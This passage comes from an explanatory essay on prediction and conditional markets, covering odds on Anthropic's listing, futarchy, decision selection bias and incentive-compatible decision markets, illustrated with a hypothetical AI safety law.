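News coverage of market odds is much easier to find. On 11 March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Polymarket's odds of US inflation reaching 2.8% had risen above 90% after the Iran war escalated. Reuters, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* have also cited odds, on subjects from Taiwan to tariffs. Schwarz thinks energy traders and shipping companies gained most from the odds on the war, because a contract can isolate one risk, while an oil price reflects many. This is plausible, but he names no company that rerouted a ship because of the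 odds. He hopes that frequent coverage will make odds a normal part of discussions at work and eventually of decisions.

There appears to be no documented case of a company, funder or government changing a decision because of market odds on AI. Some may do so privately, since a laboratory that moved a launch after reading the odds on a rival would have no reason to announce it. But Schwarz has spent years trying to sell them forecasts and would have good reason to mention an example if he knew of one.

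Investors are the most likely exception, and they could bet on Anthropic's stock market listing. By the morning of 28 October 2026, Polymarket's contract on the timing of the listing had drawn $6 million and another on the company's closing market value had drawn about $3 million, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Traders could also bet on how much money Anthropic would raise, which bank would lead the offering and which sector the index providers would put it in. Across both exchanges, these markets had drawn tens of millions of dollars. Michael Ashley Schulman, a partner at the wealth manager Cerity Partners, said the bets might help the market find an opening price. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said prediction markets were becoming integral to the way many investors speculate and manage risk.

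Anthropic listed on 19 November, in the month that The Korea Times had expected. Neither man had given an example of an investor who changed an order because of the odds, and the odds were an imprecise guide to whether to buy. The most likely range on Polymarket for Anthropic's value at the end of the first day was $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion. If the shares went on sale at a price that valued the company at $1.6 trillion, even an investor who was certain of that range would not know whether they would gain as much as 9% or lose as much as 6%. An investor could also ignore the odds and buy a contract as insurance against a poor debut, but a market with $3 million in it could protect only small holdings.

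Taking part in a market may also change people's views, whether or not anyone acts on the odds. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Moran Cerf and colleagues, which found that people who took part in a prediction market on climate outcomes became more supportive of costly climate policies. This could affect policy if bettors vote differently afterwards, but a legislator who only reads the odds would not experience the same effect.

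### Bets that depend on a policy

A conditional market is designed for the government's question. One contract pays $1 if a major AI incident happens, but counts only if the safety law passes. If the law fails, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money. A second contract pays on the same incident but counts only if the law fails. Someone who buys the first contract at a given price can expect to make:

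P(law passes) × (P(incident given law) − price)

A trader's expected profit is zero when the price equals P(incident given law), the chance of an incident if the law passes, so the market odds give that chance. The law's chance of passing affects how much traders can expect to earn by correcting a wrong price, but not the break-even price. If the law has a 31% chance of passing and the price is 10 cents too low, a buyer can expect to make only about three cents per contract.

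An exchange can get the same figure without refunds. *Conditional Markets* (Hanson, 2002) uses the example of whether moving troops would make a war more likely. One contract pays if the troops move and war follows, and another pays if the troops move at all. Dividing the first price by the second gives the chance of war if the troops move. For the AI law, a contract on "law and incident" at 7.5 cents and one on "law" at 31 cents would imply a 24% chance of an incident if the law passes.

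Futarchy, a form of government proposed by Hanson, would use such prices to choose policies. Voters would still elect representatives, who would define a measure of national welfare. A proposed policy would become law when market prices clearly indicated that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

According to notes published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, Hanson proposed in a January 2014 conversation to start with markets on the share prices of large companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that these markets would cost about $1 million to set up. He thought they would make a good demonstration because a departure is clearly defined and its consequences show up fairly soon. An AI safety law has neither advantage, since legislators may amend it several times and its benefits may take years to appear.

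### How correct odds can make a good law look harmful

Even an accurate conditional market can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and that legislators, who have some sense of the danger, are much more likely to pass the law if it is.

| World | Chance | Law passes | Incident risk with law | Incident risk without law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 30% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
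| Safe | 70% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

The law reduces the risk in both worlds. But if it passes, the world is probably dangerous:

P(dangerous given law) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

The contract with the law should therefore cost about 0.77 × 0.30 + 0.23 × 0.04, or 24 cents. If the law fails, the chance that the world is dangerous is about 9%, and the contract without the law should cost 8 cents. A government that compared the two prices would conclude that the law triples the risk.

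If a coin toss decided whether the law passed, its passage would reveal nothing about the danger, and the difference in risk with and without it would be the law's real effect. The risk would be 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 11.8% with the law and 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5% without it. Traders who knew these figures would still lose money by trading on them. Anyone who sold the first contract at 12 cents because the law lowers the risk would lose 12 cents on average whenever the law passed.

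*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an early version of this objection. In its example, voters choose between two candidates, and their choice doesn't affect the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, which is 2/7. But the attack is possible only if a hostile foreign leader stays in power, and one candidate is more likely to win if he does. The correct conditional probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 if she wins and 1/4 if the other candidate wins. Voters who relied on the market would avoid her, even though electing her wouldn't raise the risk.

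In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that a conditional market estimates P(A|B), the chance of A if one observes B, while a decision maker needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if one makes B happen. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

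### Trading up to the moment of decision

Hanson has known about this problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. He thinks it is avoidable, because the conditional and causal estimates differ only when decision-makers use information that prices don't reflect. If everything legislators know about the danger became public before the vote, and trading continued until then, the prices in a dangerous world would be 30 cents with the law and 40 cents without it. In a safe world they would be 4 and 5 cents, so the law would look better in both.

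Hanson recommends announcing the time of the decision just before it is made, so that traders need not worry about later information, and letting people with inside knowledge of the decision trade. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying extra for information just before that period starts.

Such trading is hard to reconcile with the rules on today's exchanges. Kalshi, for example, bars insiders from its main AI market. A legislator who had bet on an AI law would also have a financial reason to vote a particular way. A government could instead publish what legislators know, but some of the best evidence about dangerous AI may be classified or belong to the laboratories.

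A more radical remedy is to promise that the market alone will decide. Anders_H thought this would work in theory. Dynomight argues that it would not, and gives an example with two coins. Whichever coin has the higher market price is flipped and pays $1 for heads, while trades on the other are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. She will win if other people discover that B always lands heads, and she will get her money back if they discover that it always lands tails, because its price will collapse.

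Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who priced B far above A until Bailey told them, a day before the market closed, which kind of coin B was. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the problem arises when information arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. A decision made at the close, after the information has arrived, is based on the right price.

Dynomight has a harder version, in which the decision can come without warning. On any day, the market is as likely to close at once as to reveal whether B is the always-heads coin. If it closes, B is flipped, and a trader who bought it has a 59% chance of heads. If B's nature is revealed, she gets a refund unless B is the always-heads coin. She breaks even if she pays about 74 cents. By the same calculation, B would still cost more than A if it had only a 43% chance of being the always-heads coin. If the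 market then closed at once, B would be flipped, with a 43% chance of heads, even though A had a 60% chance.

Hanson accepts that the prices in this version are badly biased. He proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. Buyers of "B now" get a refund unless the market selects B that day, so later discoveries no longer affect what they will pay. A government could likewise run a market on whether to license advanced models at this month's meeting instead of at some point this year. This deals with the timing problem, but every meeting would need a new market, and each market would have to attract traders.

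*Futarchy is parasitic* argues that the bias would persist even with a clear deadline, because a market's choice reveals what other traders believe. Its example is a proposal for a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. Traders may believe that a market would approve such a waste only if the economy was strong. That belief would raise the price of contracts that count only if the bull goes ahead, and the high price would get it approved. A useful bailout could fail for the opposite reason, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming, and an AI safety law could fail in the same way.

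This argument depends on traders sharing such a belief, and the evidence that they do is weak so far. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that Ford's cheaper feature contracts were much too optimistic. The essay suggests that traders took Ford's willingness to test a feature as a sign that it was good. But some of those contracts covered features that Ford had never shown to customers, and Ford may have cancelled these contracts instead of settling them at zero, so poor records could explain much of the result.

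Hanson believes that decision selection bias rarely reverses a market's advice. In his example, a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with or without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The conditional prices favour keeping an executive whom the board should dismiss. He designed this as a worst case, and other relationships between the company's two values seldom produce the same mistake. But safety policy may well be an unfavourable case, because legislators are, one hopes, more likely to pass a safety law when the danger is greater, and this link distorts the odds.

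### Deciding at random

Choosing a policy by coin toss makes the choice independent of what anyone knows, which is why researchers assign treatments at random in medical trials. Imposing random laws would be harmful, so Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the system would otherwise accept, since occasionally skipping a good change does less harm than making a bad one. He expects these rejections to give good estimates of what happens without a proposal.

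Random blocking alone would hardly help with the AI law. Blocking 5% of successful votes at random would move the price without the law only from 8.0 to 8.6 cents, because nearly all the cases without the law would still come from legislators who saw little danger. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the contract would have to depend on the decision being random, and judging by these prices, it would. If the contract counted only when the law had won the vote and then lost the draw, its price would be about 32 cents. The price with the law would still be 24 cents, so the market would correctly show that the law helps. But the contract would count only 1.6% of the time, and otherwise the exchange would refund the bets.

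Another approach is to decide some votes by coin toss while keeping one pair of contracts for all votes. *Futarchy is parasitic* shows that this reduces the link between approval and underlying conditions only by the share of votes randomised, so randomising 5% of votes leaves 95% of the link. In the AI example, almost four votes in five would have to be random before the prices favoured the law.

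A government could instead let bets count only when a coin flip made the decision, and use the prices as advice the rest of the time. The correct prices would then be 11.8 and 15.5 cents. The essay's objection is that manipulation becomes cheap. Suppose a coin settles 1% of contract awards between a bad supplier and a good one, and in 80% of the other awards officials choose whichever supplier the market favours. The bad supplier can bet to keep its own price up, and it loses those bets only when the coin chooses it, which happens 0.5% of the time. In return it wins the award 79% of the time. It could stake up to 158 times the value of the award and still expect to profit. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against it, because the exchange would refund almost all of their bets too.

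### Traders who gain from a worse choice

Even traders with no interest in the policy may have a reason to mislead the decision maker. Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, in which a manager will hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she only raises A to 70%, the manager hires B, the market cancels her bet on A, and she earns nothing. She does better by also pushing B's odds below 70%. The manager then hires A, the market cancels her false bet on B, and she profits from her accurate bet on A. The manager ends up with a developer who has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

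Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had proved that this problem is general, because no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Brown and McCormick emphasise that the trader who causes the worse choice can be fully informed and have no stake in the result outside the market. An ordinary prediction market on whether a model will be released by June avoids this problem, because the exchange settles it whatever the odds were.

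The solution of Chen and colleagues is to give every option some chance of selection and to increase the payoffs on unlikely ones. If the manager will hire a developer with probability d, the market multiplies every gain or loss on that developer by 1/d. A bet that counts 5% of the time pays or costs 20 times as much, so its average value is the same as if it always counted:

d × (1/d) × score = score

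The expert can no longer gain by changing whom the manager hires, so if she forecasts only once, she does best to forecast honestly. If she can trade more than once, she might still mislead other traders early on and profit from their mistakes later. The scaling also addresses the objection about the bad supplier, who would now expect to lose the full cost of propping up its price. Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts of this kind can't be guaranteed if any option has no chance of being chosen.

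Dynomight has a theorem that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the market always cancels bets when the price falls below some level. Two traders who agree about the cases where bets stand but disagree about the cases where bets are cancelled will pay the same price, so nobody can tell from the price which of them is right. The theorem does not contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because they never rule an option out.

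This method exposes whoever funds the market to a much larger possible loss. In a small market run by Hanson's automated market maker, the operator can normally lose at most $69. If an option has a 5% chance of selection, that limit rises to $1,386, and at 0.5% it is $13,863. Making the random choice rarer protects the government from bad decisions but raises the maximum loss, which becomes unlimited if there is no randomness.

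The method also pays people for forecasts through a scoring rule, while Kalshi and Polymarket customers buy and sell contracts. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) studied how to create similar incentives with traded contracts. In January 2026, Brown and McCormick still described using such a market for real-world decisions as a hard problem.

### Conditional markets on AI policy

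Some cryptocurrency projects use futarchy. *Futarchy is parasitic* concedes that it may suit them, because a coin's value depends largely on confidence, so a decision that signals confidence may itself raise that value. There appears to be no real-money conditional market on an AI law or regulation. Kalshi had a 2025 contract on whether a federal AI regulation law would pass, but no second contract on what the law would achieve. Scott Alexander's question of whether selling chips to China would help China win the AI race has the right form for a conditional market, but the market would need an agreed definition of winning.

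Even if an exchange listed the contracts on the AI law and solved the causal problem, their prices would differ by only 3.7 cents. In May 2026 the bid-ask spread on Claude in Kalshi's main AI market was two cents. If both contracts had that spread, the difference between their midpoints could be off by two cents in either direction, more than half of the law's effect. Any tendency to overprice cheap contracts would add to the error. The market would be most useful for policies with large effects, but experts are also most likely to agree about those policies without a market.

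Another method is to run separate conditional markets for a dangerous world and a safe one, and weight their prices by the probability of each world. Anders_H considered this and thought it impractical. In the example, it gives the correct 11.8% for the law (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04). But the contracts would need a written test for whether the world was dangerous, which is much of what people disagree about. Ten yes-or-no factors would also require 2,048 conditional markets, and the exchange would cancel all but one of them.

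Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them like observational statistics and combine them with other evidence. A legislator who saw odds of 24% with the AI law and 8% without it should first ask whether legislators would pass it mainly if AI were dangerous. If so, the gap may mostly reflect how much traders trust legislators to recognise danger.
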